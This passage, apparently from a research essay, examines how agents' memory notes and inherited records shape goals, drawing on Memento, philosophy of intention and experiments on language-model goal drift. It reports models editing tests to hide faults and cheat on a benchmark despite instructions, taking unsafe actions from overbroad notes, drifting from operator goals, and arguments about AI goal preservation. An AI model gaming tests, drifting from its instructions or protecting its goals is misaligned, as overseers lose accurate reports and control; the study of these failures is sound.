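The user may well have meant the instruction broadly. Someone who says "you don't need to keep asking me" would be annoyed by an agent that asked again the next day. The formal account takes sc(H) as given, but in practice somebody has to judge it from a few words. Two other models gave ratings within one level of the first model's on at least 94% of notes, although models might share a bias. Still, it is hard to believe that the user meant to waive questions about a million-dollar payment. The writer may reasonably have been unsure how far the permission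 went, but the notes rarely recorded any doubt.

### When the note is narrow or the record complete

Narrower notes were not much safer than broad ones, so breadth is not the whole problem. Agents acted unsafely 79% of the time with notes in the three narrowest of the five levels of breadth and 86% of the time with notes in the broadest. A person who read notes before approving them might therefore approve many that cause harm.

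The wording may still matter in ways this scale does not measure. When Liang and colleagues started the memory file with a long profile of the user's unrelated interests, Sonnet-4.6 wrote fewer notes containing a standing rule, and its average rate of unsafe action fell from 80% to 53%. The notes that did contain one were about as harmful as before. The other models showed no comparable improvement.

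One of the feedback experiments shows how a reader can overlook a condition that is still in the note. A user who had just failed an exam asked for kindness, and Opus-4.7 wrote in its note that it should lead with warmth when the user was "venting or hurting". In a later session, the user asked for comments on a solution to a probability problem and showed no sign of distress. The solution reduced 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221. Opus-4.7 missed the error in two of ten runs without a note, and in nine of ten with notes written after requests for kindness.

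Notes from users who wanted strict criticism had the opposite effect, leading Opus-4.7 to report flaws in 60% of 40 sound arguments, compared with about 1% without a note. An agent that has learned to be either kind or strict can give a worse assessment than one that remembers nothing.

A full transcript is a useful comparison because it contains the user's exact words and the chore that prompted them. In the formal account its scope equals sc(H), so any harm it causes must come from the reader. Transcripts of the confirmation sessions raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet-4.6 and Opus-4.7, and notes produced rates 1.1 to 4.3 times higher. But when the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, transcripts did about as much damage as notes for Sonnet-4.6 and both Opus models. Liang and colleagues cannot yet explain why.

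A reader might follow a note more readily than a transcript, even if both had the same scope, because a note is shorter and reads more like an order. The difference between the two rates therefore does not measure how much harm comes from bad writing.

### Test repairs that turned into cheating

Notes about procedures can overgeneralize just as notes about users' wishes can. Liang and colleagues gave agents a series of small programs, each with a failing automated test. Each program was correct and locked against editing, but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten of these repairs, an agent had often written in its notes that the locked program was right and the test should change.

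The agents then faced 50 cases in which the locked program was a broken safeguard and the test was correct, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the fault. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. It also gives the percentage of unsafe actions in the everyday tasks where the agent should have consulted the user.

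| Model | Unsafe actions: no memory | Transcript | Note | Hidden faults: no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-4.6 | 0.4 | 34 | 79 | 11 | 45 | 78 |
| Opus-4.7 | 0.6 | 23 | 58 | 12 | 9 | 77 |
| Sonnet-5 | 11 | 14 | 39 | 3 | 1 | 82 |
| Opus-4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 41 |
| Fable-5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With the safeguards in place, transcripts did much less harm than notes, and only Sonnet-4.6 hid more faults after reading the transcripts. An agent with the transcripts could see that fixing the test had been right because each earlier program had changed on purpose. A rule to fix the test omits that reason.

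In about four-fifths of the tests agents weakened, they changed the expected answer to match the fault. Opus-4.7 did this to the test for a permission check that wrongly let an unknown user delete things. It wrote that this looked like a real security bug, but edited the test anyway because that was the usual repair. Anyone who later corrected the program would see the test fail and might think the correction was wrong.

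Liang and colleagues then used ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade agents to modify the tests and told them to stop if they found a flawed one. Notes from the ten honest repairs raised Opus-4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus-4.7, 16 for Sonnet-5 and 4 for Sonnet-4.6. In both the Opus and Sonnet families, the newer model was affected more. Fable-5, the strongest of the five, rose only from 18% to 19%.

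These rates count every run that reached a 300-message limit as honest. Among the runs that finished, Fable-5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%, so Fable-5 may be less resistant than the main figure suggests. Opus-4.8's rate rose from 60% to 95%.

In one run, Opus-4.8 first observed that the task was unlike the small programs in its notes, and it left the tests alone. After a failed submission, it decided that the task matched the familiar pattern exactly and edited the test. Its first reading of the note's scope was correct, and it changed that reading only when applying the note became a way to pass.

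### What the simulations leave open

Liang and colleagues designed these experiments to provoke the failure. They scripted the chores and chose later tasks outside the scope of the notes, so P(x ≠ c₀) in the minimal example was 1. The results show that an honest note can cause serious harm, but not how often it does in ordinary use, where many later tasks resemble the ones that produced the notes. An agent that spent 95% of its time on routine clean-ups would cause far less harm with the same notes, and the notes would save its user many unnecessary questions.

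The researchers also loaded each note automatically at the start of the session, under a heading that identified it as the agent's memory. Some real agents load their notes this way, but others search a large store and retrieve only what seems relevant. If the task is to make a payment, that search might never retrieve a note about deleting benchmark results. An agent with years of notes might also find others that correct the impression, such as a record of a time when the user was glad it had asked. Unrelated material is less likely to help, since adding a profile of the user's hobbies did not reliably make the notes safer.

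Retrieval does not remove the danger, however. *remembering more* describes a programming assistant that, over weeks of routine tasks, has become used to working close to passwords and other credentials. A user asks it to write a script that checks whether a service is running properly, and it saves a note on how to do the check. When the user later asks for the check, the assistant retrieves the note, follows it and exposes the credentials. The note is about exactly the task the user requested, so a more selective search would have retrieved it too.

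## Whether notes make a goal more fixed or easier to change

A note about method can spoil a single task, but a note about an agent's goal can redirect everything the agent does afterwards or keep it working long after it should have stopped. Leonard's notes have both effects on the same goal, which is possible because a goal has several parts.

A goal's wording is the sentence that states it. Its target is the person, object or result that the agent takes the sentence to mean. Its stopping condition is what would count as achieving it, and its motive is why the agent cares about it. A woman who writes "buy Anna's present" on a list may have a particular book in mind. She will be finished once she has bought it, and she is doing it because she is fond of Anna. She may buy the wrong book if she forgets which one she meant, or buy it twice if she forgets that she already has it.

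Leonard's goal is tattooed on his chest, and its wording never changes. But his target has changed from the real attacker, if Teddy is telling the truth, to Jimmy and then to Teddy. Leonard knows that killing John G. would end the hunt, but he can't tell whether he has already done it. His motive comes from memories older than any of his notes.

### Why the hunt does not end

People whose memory works normally usually stop pursuing a goal once they have achieved it, though not always. Möschl et al. (2020) review research on how people deactivate completed intentions, and on commission errors, in which someone repeats a finished task, such as taking a pill twice. A written instruction stays the same after someone has carried it out. If an agent records each completion with probability s, and repeats the task whenever it finds no record, it will do the task 1/s times on average, and if s is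 zero it will never stop. An agent that records 95% of its payments will pay each bill about 1.05 times on average. On Teddy's account, Leonard never records his completed revenge, so he keeps pursuing one that, as Hopkins puts it, he can never attain because he already has.

An agent may also keep a goal after losing the reasons for it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which researchers asked people twice why they had acquired a particular CD. Only one in five gave consistent reasons, and the most common change was to invent new ones. People who do this may never notice that they have forgotten their original reason. Leonard has little need to invent reasons, because he remembers the attack.

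He cannot come to feel differently about it. Hopkins draws on the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who thought that memories of events do more than store information. Suppose a man leaves a family party angry with his relatives. Years later he may remember the anger but feel only resignation, because he understands them better. Or he may realise that he helped to ruin the party, feel ashamed, and behave better at the next one. The party still affects his behaviour, but how it does so now depends on what he has learned since. Wollheim describes this by saying that the dispositions behind such memories have histories.

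Leonard's memory of the attack has no such history. Kania points out that each time Leonard's recent memory fails, he continues psychologically from the man he was on the night of the attack, not from the man he was ten minutes ago. In one scene he burns some of his wife's belongings on waste ground and says that he can't remember to forget her. He has probably burned others before. Hopkins argues that time alone would not help him, because he needs later events that he can remember and set against the attack.

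A working memory makes this kind of recovery possible but does not guarantee it. Hopkins mentions Queen Victoria, whose grief for Prince Albert apparently dominated her life for twenty years. Leonard's feelings, meanwhile, may not be completely fixed. His moods can outlast his memory of what caused them, so he might grow calmer without knowing why. But he would still find the same instructions on his chest, with no memory of a calmer life to weigh against them.

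### Sticking to a plan after its reasons have gone

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains why it is often sensible to stick to a plan instead of constantly reconsidering it. Deliberating takes time, people build other plans around the ones they have already made, and friends are reluctant to make plans with someone known for changing his mind. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped after reconsidering it, if the improvement would not have been worth the trouble.

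Bratman considers when new information should make someone reconsider a plan. A man who has decided to go to the theatre must reconsider if he learns that he can't get there, but he needn't if he merely learns of another reason to go. Other cases fall in between, such as finding that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. In these cases people mostly rely on habit to decide whether to reconsider, and Bratman judges the habit by how well it serves them in the long run. But if it is obvious to someone that he would do better to reconsider, he should, unless he has a special reason to distrust his judgement.

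This account works less well for someone who has forgotten his reasons. Suppose the man finds only a note that says "Theatre, 7.30". He can't tell if the tickets cost more than he expected, because he doesn't remember what he expected. If he chose the theatre because a piano concert was too expensive, he won't know that a poster advertising cheap seats at the concert is a reason to reconsider. Like a coding agent with an unexplained instruction, he may wrongly keep or drop the plan.

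In *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, Hirshleifer and Welch (2002) consider a person or firm that remembers past actions but not the reasons for them. Forgetting the reasons makes old policies more likely to continue in a stable environment, but can make them less likely to continue in a volatile one.

Suppose a note tells a software agent to use library A instead of library B. The writer's evidence was equally likely to have been weak, giving a probability of 2/3 that A was better, or strong, giving 8/9. New evidence favours B by odds of 3 to 1. An agent that remembered the old evidence would switch to B if it had been weak (odds of 2 to 1 for A) and stay with A if it had been strong (8 to 1). An agent with only the note has to use the average probability, 7/9, which is odds of 3.5 to 1. This slightly outweighs the new evidence, so the agent stays with A even if the original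 evidence was weak.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that later updates have reversed which library is better. The average probability falls to about 0.72, or odds of 2.6 to 1, so the agent with only the note always switches. An agent with full memory would still stay with A whenever the old evidence was strong.

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, sets out when a person may act on a record of a past decision without deliberating again. They must have good reason to think that the record is accurate and that their earlier self was a competent judge. They must not be in a better position to decide now than they were then. The earlier self must also have decided based on the cares and values the person has now, so that the person could expect to reach the same conclusion in equally good conditions.

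Leonard probably meets the requirement about values, since he wanted revenge when he wrote Fact 6 and still wants it when he reads it. But he can't tell whether the writer was competent or honest, and the writer was lying. Ferrero distinguishes decisions that guide a later self from devices that manipulate that self by adding considerations unrelated to the merits of the case. Fact 6 is closer to such a device, although Leonard experiences it as guidance.

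In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) describes another part of Bratman's approach, on which a plan can rationally withstand later changes of preference because of how the planner expects to feel about having completed it. Leonard cannot expect to feel anything about having completed his plan, because he will forget doing so. When Natalie tells him this, he answers that his wife deserves revenge whether or not he knows about it. That answer protects his plan from her objection, but it also means he never expects to feel satisfied and stop.

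### When forgotten motives make rules too strict

A related puzzle is why people keep resolutions such as jogging twice a week when nobody enforces them. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) suggest that people are unsure how strong their will is and judge it by what they have done. A lapse matters because it may convince them that they are weak and should stop trying. This requires them to have forgotten part of what they felt at the time, because someone who remembered her temptations perfectly would already know how strong her will was.

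Suppose a woman has resolved to practise the piano every evening. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she is strong-willed, and she will give up the piano if that probability falls below 0.5. She is well on 60% of evenings and ill on the rest. Suppose first that a strong-willed person would practise when well and rest when ill, while a weak-willed person would always rest.

If she remembers that she was ill, missing an evening tells her nothing, because either kind of person would have rested. If she remembers only that she missed it, the probability that she is strong-willed becomes

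(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.48

and she gives up. If she is strong-willed, foresees this and values the habit enough, she will practise even when she is ill. But if strong-willed people never rest, any lapse is proof of weakness, so she can't allow herself a single exception. To be able to rest when ill, she would need to start with a confidence of more than about 0.71.

Bénabou and Tirole compare this behaviour to that of misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, who may deny themselves things even when doing so does more harm than good. Forgetting can have the opposite effect on a weak-willed person. She may practise on an easy evening to protect her opinion of herself if she will remember whether she was ill, but she has less reason to make the effort if she can always tell herself later that she was probably ill.

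A diary that says "did not practise" and leaves out the illness may therefore be worse than no diary. Bénabou and Tirole find that a compulsive person can be better off forgetting her lapses altogether. But records can also help in another version of their model, where the person can write down each evening that she kept her resolution and later treats a blank page as a lapse. If making an honest entry takes little effort and faking a convincing one takes enough, she keeps the resolution more often with the diary than without it.

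The model does not explain Leonard's desire for revenge, which has nothing to do with testing his willpower. It may better fit his attachment to his system. He thinks discipline separates him from Sammy, so he has a motive to follow the system strictly even when it serves him badly.

### How one entry redirects the search

Almost everyone Leonard meets manages to influence him, even though his grief and the wording of his goal are fixed. Teddy directs him to Jimmy, Natalie sends him after Dodd, and Leonard uses a licence number to direct himself to Teddy. Teddy and Leonard can each choose the next John G. by supplying a suspect, without changing what Leonard wants.

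The fixed wording makes the substitution harder to notice. If Leonard woke up with a tattoo about an unfamiliar crime, he would probably wonder where it came from. But Fact 6 appears alongside the old facts, so it looks like progress in the same investigation.

Kania observes that Leonard could have shot Teddy at once, or written a note starting a new quest to kill him for what he had really done. One reason not to write that note is that Leonard would not remember Teddy exploiting him, and reading about it might not make him angry enough to kill. Calling Teddy his wife's murderer gives Leonard a motive he will still feel, which is his grief for her.

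This also limits what a note can do. Leonard probably wouldn't act on a caption telling him to learn the violin. A language-model agent can be easier to redirect, because training may have made it generally willing to carry out whatever task it finds in its context. Someone who edits its task file doesn't have to appeal to an old grievance, though the model may still refuse a task it was trained to reject.

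A false note can also lead an agent to drop a goal it hasn't achieved. If someone had tattooed "I've done it" on Leonard's chest before he caught the real John G., Leonard might have stopped looking. Similarly, an agent that finds a broken feature marked as complete may move on to the next one. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) discusses plans that people abandon without reconsidering them. Losing a note can have this effect, since the plan disappears without anyone deciding against it.

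### What makes a goal more or less stable

Whether notes make a goal more fixed or easier to change depends mostly on who can edit them. If only one person can, the goal is about as stable as that person's intentions. If every session can rewrite the notes, small risks accumulate. For example, if each session has a 1% chance of changing the goal, only about 37% of files will still have their original goal after 100 sessions. Making the notes read-only removes this risk, but it also prevents a session from correcting a goal that was wrong from the start.

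Permanent notes keep a goal fixed only if someone also controls what gets added. Leonard can't easily remove a tattoo, but he can always add one, and the tattoo of Fact 6 changes his target while leaving the others intact. An agent with an append-only log has the same weakness if it acts on the latest entry without checking who wrote it.

Recording the reasons for a goal makes it easier to change when it should change, and often harder to change when it shouldn't. Suppose Fact 6 recorded that a neighbour had seen the killer's car and written down its licence number. Leonard could look for the neighbour, and if she said she had seen no car, he could drop the suspect. Someone who wanted to mislead him would have to invent a witness as well as a number. Recording when the goal ends helps in a similar way, if the note specifies what counts as success and how to check it. The words "find John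 G." give Leonard no way to recognise that he has already found him.

A reader who doubted every note equally would be hard to redirect, but he would also doubt a note telling him that his work was done. He would have to rely on what he knew without notes. For Leonard, that is the attack and his desire for revenge, so he might keep hunting even without a suspect. In the film, he trusts the tattoos that keep him hunting and doubts Teddy, who has told him that the hunt is over.

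### A goal, or information about a goal

When Leonard reads a tattoo, he may be recovering a goal he already had, or he may be learning what an earlier self wanted and then deciding what to do. Grünbaum's *Memory and Commitment to Do* argues for the second description. By contrast, a person who stops assembling IKEA furniture to have lunch can go back to it without deciding again whether to build it. Grünbaum thinks this person has kept the commitment to build it as well as the information that they were building something.

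On this view, Leonard keeps only information. If he finds the words "Find him and kill him", he can't tell whether they express an intention, describe one he has already carried out, or are an order to someone else. Grünbaum compares the note to a stranger's message in a bottle, whose reader should deliberate before acting. He adds that moving the notes inside Leonard's head would not help. Someone who remembered only facts about his past decisions would still have to decide again each time, and his plans would be unstable.

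Yet Leonard's hunt is very stable. One explanation is that he decides again each time, but always from the same grief, so he reaches the same answer. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) describes a family of theories that explain all long-term projects in roughly this way, as a series of immediate choices. Memory supplies the facts and values behind each choice, and the project lasts because these stay much the same. The paper argues that such theories cannot explain how people resist temptation. Its example is a person who has to do something burdensome before Friday and can put it off each day, though waiting increases the risk that something will prevent it.

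Some numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the task is an unpleasant telephone call that costs 10 units of effort, while failing to make it costs 30. Each day of delay brings a 10% chance that something will prevent the call altogether, and the caller counts any effort she must make today as double. On Sunday she prefers to call on Monday, at a cost of 10, because waiting until Thursday has an expected cost of

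0.729 × 10 + 0.271 × 30 ≈ 15.4

On Monday the call feels like a burden of 20, so she puts it off. She does the same on Tuesday and Wednesday, then calls on Thursday if she still can. By waiting, she runs a 27% risk of failing. A note that says "call on Monday" doesn't help, because she hasn't forgotten the plan. She needs the matter to be settled before Monday.

Information can therefore sustain a goal when the reader's motive is steady, as Leonard's is, but it may fail when the motive rises and falls. But Grünbaum may underestimate what Leonard keeps. Bratman holds that people mostly resist reconsidering their plans out of habit, and Leonard has a habit of trusting his tattoos. Perhaps the tattoos record what he is committed to, and the habit keeps him from reconsidering it. If so, reading a tattoo restores something like an intention. However, he trusts all his tattoos, so he is just as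 committed to one whose content he made up.

### Lasting goals in AI systems

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to preserve it, because a later version with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the original one. How far this applies to an agent that relies on notes depends on where its goal comes from.

If notes carry only information, a lasting goal requires a lasting motive in the model. Its trained parameters could supply one, since they normally stay the same between sessions. If someone deleted its files, such a model would lose its progress and plans but might return to the same aim, much as Leonard would. It would also have a reason to leave reliable notes for later sessions, so the argument applies to it quite directly.

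The argument is weaker if the model has only a general tendency to follow its notes. During a session, it might protect the file from changes, but only if it cares about what happens after the session ends. Once somebody replaces the goal in the file, the model will have no attachment to the old goal in the next session and no reason to restore it. If a habit of following notes is enough to make their contents the model's goals, then the goal belongs to the model and the file together. It can last as long as the file does, and anyone who copies the file to a hundred instances gives them all the same goal.

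Replacing an agent's notes file would help to show whether its goal is held in the model or only in the notes. If the old goal returned with no trace of it left in the agent's surroundings, it would probably be held in the model. Measurements of goal drift, an agent's departure over time from its original objective, answer only part of this question, because an agent could follow a file consistently and still drop the goal once the file changed.

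Designers could also make an agent persistent on purpose. Bratman discusses a puzzle in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives before the time to drink, so there is then no reason to go through with it, and someone who knows this in advance will find it hard to form the intention. The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks a rational person should resolve to drink and then do so, because people with this policy get the money. Bratman disagrees, because following through would mean ignoring an obvious reason to stop. But he suggests that the designer of an artificial planner could choose whichever policy works best overall, even if it sometimes makes the machine continue when stopping is clearly better. Such an agent might keep a goal for a long time with no desire to preserve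 it. Unless its designer also gave it a way to check where its plans came from, it would persist just as firmly with a plan that someone else had put in its file.

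## What language-model agents do with goals and records they inherit

When an agent learns its goal from its context, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions at the top of the context) may state one goal while the history below shows an agent working towards another. Since 2025, researchers have tested which goal language models follow in this situation.

### Trading stocks under pressure

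Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, study goal drift, an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions. They judge it by behaviour alone and make no claim about what a model wants. In their simulation, a model manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its goal, set in the system prompt, is either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter it receives a budget and a list of stocks. No stock serves both goals, so the model has to choose between them.

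The researchers then pressured the agents without telling them to change their goals. An agent that was supposed to cut emissions might read that rival funds were doing better, and one that was supposed to make money might get emails complaining about pollution. Once an agent started to drift, it received news articles approving of its new direction.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some extent. Arike and colleagues measured drift as the share of the budget that an agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift was 0.51 to 0.93 for agents pursuing profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents cutting emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal significantly reduced drift in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its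 goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Some agents had to pursue the opposite goal first, as a step towards their real one. For example, a fund might need to reach $5 billion before it could make large environmental investments. The longer this phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from their real goal afterwards. Arike and colleagues suspect that pattern-matching is the cause, because as the context grew longer, models became more likely to repeat the kind of action that already filled it.

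### Taking over from a weaker model

If models repeat what fills their context, they might also pick up another model's mistakes. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in the same simulation. They measured drift in quarter t as

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Sₜ − Mₜ) / Bₜ

where Sₜ is the money in stocks that serve the goal in the system prompt, Mₜ is the money in stocks that serve the opposing goal, and Bₜ is the total budget. If an agent has 80 of its 100 units in the right stocks and 20 in the wrong ones, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2. If it keeps the 20 in cash, its score is 0.1. A score of 0 means that the agent is following its goal completely, and 1 means that it has drifted completely. An agent can return to 0 by selling the wrong stocks and buying the right ones, which it could not do on Arike and colleagues' cumulative measure.

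Menon and colleagues first ran the original test for 30 quarters, with profit as the goal. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted, while the newer models showed only minor fluctuations. The newer models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The thinking versions reason at length before they act.

The researchers then took a single run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from profit towards low emissions, and had each newer model continue it for 10 quarters. The system prompt still gave profit as the goal. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini generally moved the fund further from that goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised that the goal was profit but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to it consistently. Most models' results varied widely from run to run.

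Qwen3's words show the change. In the original test it wrote that "my sole objective remains profit maximization". After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, it praised one holding for "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability". Apex Capital had made no such commitment. The only signs of one that Qwen3 had were its predecessor's trades and messages from stakeholders who were pleased with them.

A long record of this kind can seem like much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a reader treats each quarter of green investing as weak evidence that the firm now wants low emissions, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the quarters were independent, thirty of them would multiply the odds by 1.2³⁰, or about 237. But if one early lapse led to all the others, the thirty quarters together should count for little more than one. The experiment does not show that models reason this way, and simple imitation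 would produce the same trades.

### Right goal, wrong portfolio

Menon and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini complete a temporary phase of cutting emissions, after which the fund was supposed to pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini went on cutting emissions for another 10 quarters before a newer model took over. When the temporary phase had lasted 16 quarters, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking Gemini consistently reduced their drift to zero within 10 quarters. When it had lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did.

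Most of the other models correctly identified profit as the new goal. They spent each new quarter's budget on profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Qwen3 did the same in a run it had managed from the start. It identified two holdings as poor performers and good candidates for sale, then kept them because nobody had explicitly ordered it to sell.

An agent that leaves its inherited investments alone can get a high drift score even if it invests all its new money correctly. Suppose it inherits 300 units of environmental stocks, receives 10 new units a quarter, and prices stay the same. If it invests the new money correctly for ten quarters and sells nothing, it ends with a score of 0.75. An agent that still believed in the old goal would score 1. Menon and colleagues count both as drift, because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including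 money already invested. But an agent that leaves its inheritance alone needs a different correction from one that has mistaken its goal.

Clearer instructions sometimes helped. When Menon and colleagues removed the sentence about existing investments from the prompt, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully from GPT-4o-mini's drift. Most other models did about as well or slightly worse without that sentence.

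### When the record holds a goal in place

In another test, each model continued its own record. It pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change in a new message. The model now had instructions to cut emissions and a history of buying oil companies. Menon and colleagues counted it as having switched goals if its drift from the profit goal averaged above 0.8 over the next 10 quarters. Models almost always followed one goal or the other.

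Qwen3 and the standard Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, and the thinking Claude also adapted well. In one run, the thinking Claude said, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It was right to change course, but it had in fact followed its instructions faithfully for 15 quarters. That work looked like a mistake because the edited prompt left no trace of the old goal.

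A record can therefore lead an agent to abandon a goal or to keep it. Qwen3 abandoned profit when its history showed a fund pursuing environmental goals, and kept pursuing profit when its history showed a fund making money. Both times it continued the behavior in the record. This looks like drift when the record has departed from the instructions, and like stubbornness when the instructions have changed. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift could be harder to correct, but GPT-5.1 ignored its predecessor's mistakes and still accepted a new goal from its operator.

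Models might do well on these tests if they generally put the system prompt above everything else. To check this, the researchers asked agents for profit in the system prompt and then for low emissions in a user message, with no other pressure. The table compares the results of three tests.

| Model | Taking over GPT-4o-mini's drift | Goal changed in system prompt | User contradicts system prompt |
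|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Switched | Always followed system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Switched | Always followed system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept old goal | Next best after the GPT models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Switched | Mostly followed user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Knew the goal, recovered imperfectly | Switched | Mostly followed user |
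| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopted some drift | Kept old goal | Mostly followed user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Knew the goal, recovered imperfectly | Switched | Better than the standard version |

Qwen3 followed the system prompt fairly well when a user openly contradicted it, but not when a long history did. Perhaps a conflict between two instructions is easier to detect than one between an instruction and a pattern of past behavior. Gemini switched goals as soon as the system prompt changed, so it could read the prompt and seems to have given the user's instructions priority.

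### An emergency-room queue

Menon and colleagues repeated the main experiments in a simulated emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were, while patients died and the local news investigated. Drift was the share of pairs, each with one insured and one uninsured patient, in which the agent put the uninsured patient first. With two insured and two uninsured patients, there are four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is ahead of both insured patients and the other is last, two of the four pairs are in the wrong order and the score is 0.5.

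Most newer models again resisted the pressure, except the standard Gemini and the thinking Claude, although scores fluctuated more than in the trading test. Inherited drift had much less effect here. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini in the pressure test, only Qwen3 showed notable drift. When the record included a temporary goal, only Qwen3 and the standard Gemini failed to recover fully.

The researchers think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio with many tools. They also mention the length of the simulations and the models' own values. What the agent inherits may matter too. Patients leave the queue as doctors see them, so an old mistake can disappear without the agent doing anything, whereas an unwanted stock stays until someone sells it.

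The score in this test measures only how far the agent drifts from its instructions, so a low score is little evidence of good behaviour. An agent with no drift lets a dying patient wait behind an insured one with a minor complaint.

### What newer studies add

These experiments used whole transcripts, but an agent that depends on notes usually inherits far less. It would miss many of the actions it might imitate, but also details that could reveal a mistake. In *The Memory Trap*, notes mostly did more harm than transcripts, so agents that inherit notes could drift more than Menon and colleagues found. Their models also date from 2024 and 2025, and their agents always had a clear choice between two goals. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) criticises this design for its hostile pressure and artificial score. It tested whether agents kept to legal limits instead, and they still broke a limit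 in two of the fifteen runs in which the prompt stated the task's purpose.

On some newer models, a bad record alone has little effect. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models short histories of harmful decisions and asked them to choose what to do next. The strongest Claude and GPT models almost never continued the harm, but when their instructions asked them to stay consistent with the history, they continued it more than nine times in ten. The same request rarely led to harm when the history was harmless. Some Gemini and DeepSeek models often continued the harm without any such request. The models had to choose without reasoning first, so they may have chosen worse than they would in normal use.

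A model's values also affect which goals it drops. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in a project file that a coding agent loads when it starts, similar to Claude Code's instruction files. They gave the agent 12 programming requests, with comments in the code urging it to break the rule. GPT-5 mini kept to a rule that favoured security over speed, but it broke a rule that favoured speed over security more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly obeyed both rules. In other tests, Haiku also gave way to comments that appealed to security or privacy, while Grok drifted away from privacy.

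The file supplies the wording, one of the four parts of a goal, but a model seems to bring something like a motive of its own. An instruction that agrees with this motive may therefore be harder to override than one that conflicts with it. Someone trying to redirect such an agent could invent a security problem, much as Leonard makes himself hunt Teddy by naming him as his wife's killer.

Long histories can also affect a model's manner. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took snapshots of real programming sessions and asked models unrelated questions at each point, such as which programming language they liked best. After a long session, many models stated preferences they would normally deny having. The change often appeared early, and summarising the context did not reliably remove it. Shuffled parts of the session had a similar effect, as did an unrelated session, so the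 change probably did not depend on one particular history. The study found a change in manner rather than goals, but it suggests that an earlier session can still affect an agent that has only a summary of it.

Other studies look at notes that agents pass to one another. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents in a chain had to learn the rules of unfamiliar worlds and leave notes for their successors. All six models did worse this way than when one agent kept its own memory. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal 57% of the time late in the chain, compared with 74% when it kept its own memory. Repeatedly compressing the notes accounted for more of the loss than changing agents did. The agents writing the notes had often not yet worked out the rules, so even careful notes could not have passed them on.

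Successor agents can lose restrictions as well as knowledge. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether a fixed restriction survived being passed from one agent to the next. It survived in every case when the second agent received it directly, but in only 65.8% of cases when the handover mentioned a plan or deadline before the restriction, or left an unresolved approval for someone else to deal with.

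Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, removed an agent's stored plan in a simple game. The rate at which the agent abandoned its course rose from 0 with the plan to 1 without it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the goal was in the record and not in the model, because the result is partly built into the measure. In the runs without a stored plan, Arjmandi's software worked out what the plan would have been and counted every departure from it, though the agent could hardly have followed a plan it had never seen. The result also comes from a single game, the measure was available for only two of the three runs without the plan, and no agent completed a level.

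Agents can also inherit goals outside experiments. In July 2026, agents running on a newer OpenAI model found messages left by earlier agents and continued those agents' project.

### Whether a model recognises its own text

An agent that knew someone else had written part of its history would have reason to discount that part. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes a test of whether models can tell. Researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly, asked what it made the model think of, and filled in the word "bread" as the model's reply. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically apologised and called the reply an accident.

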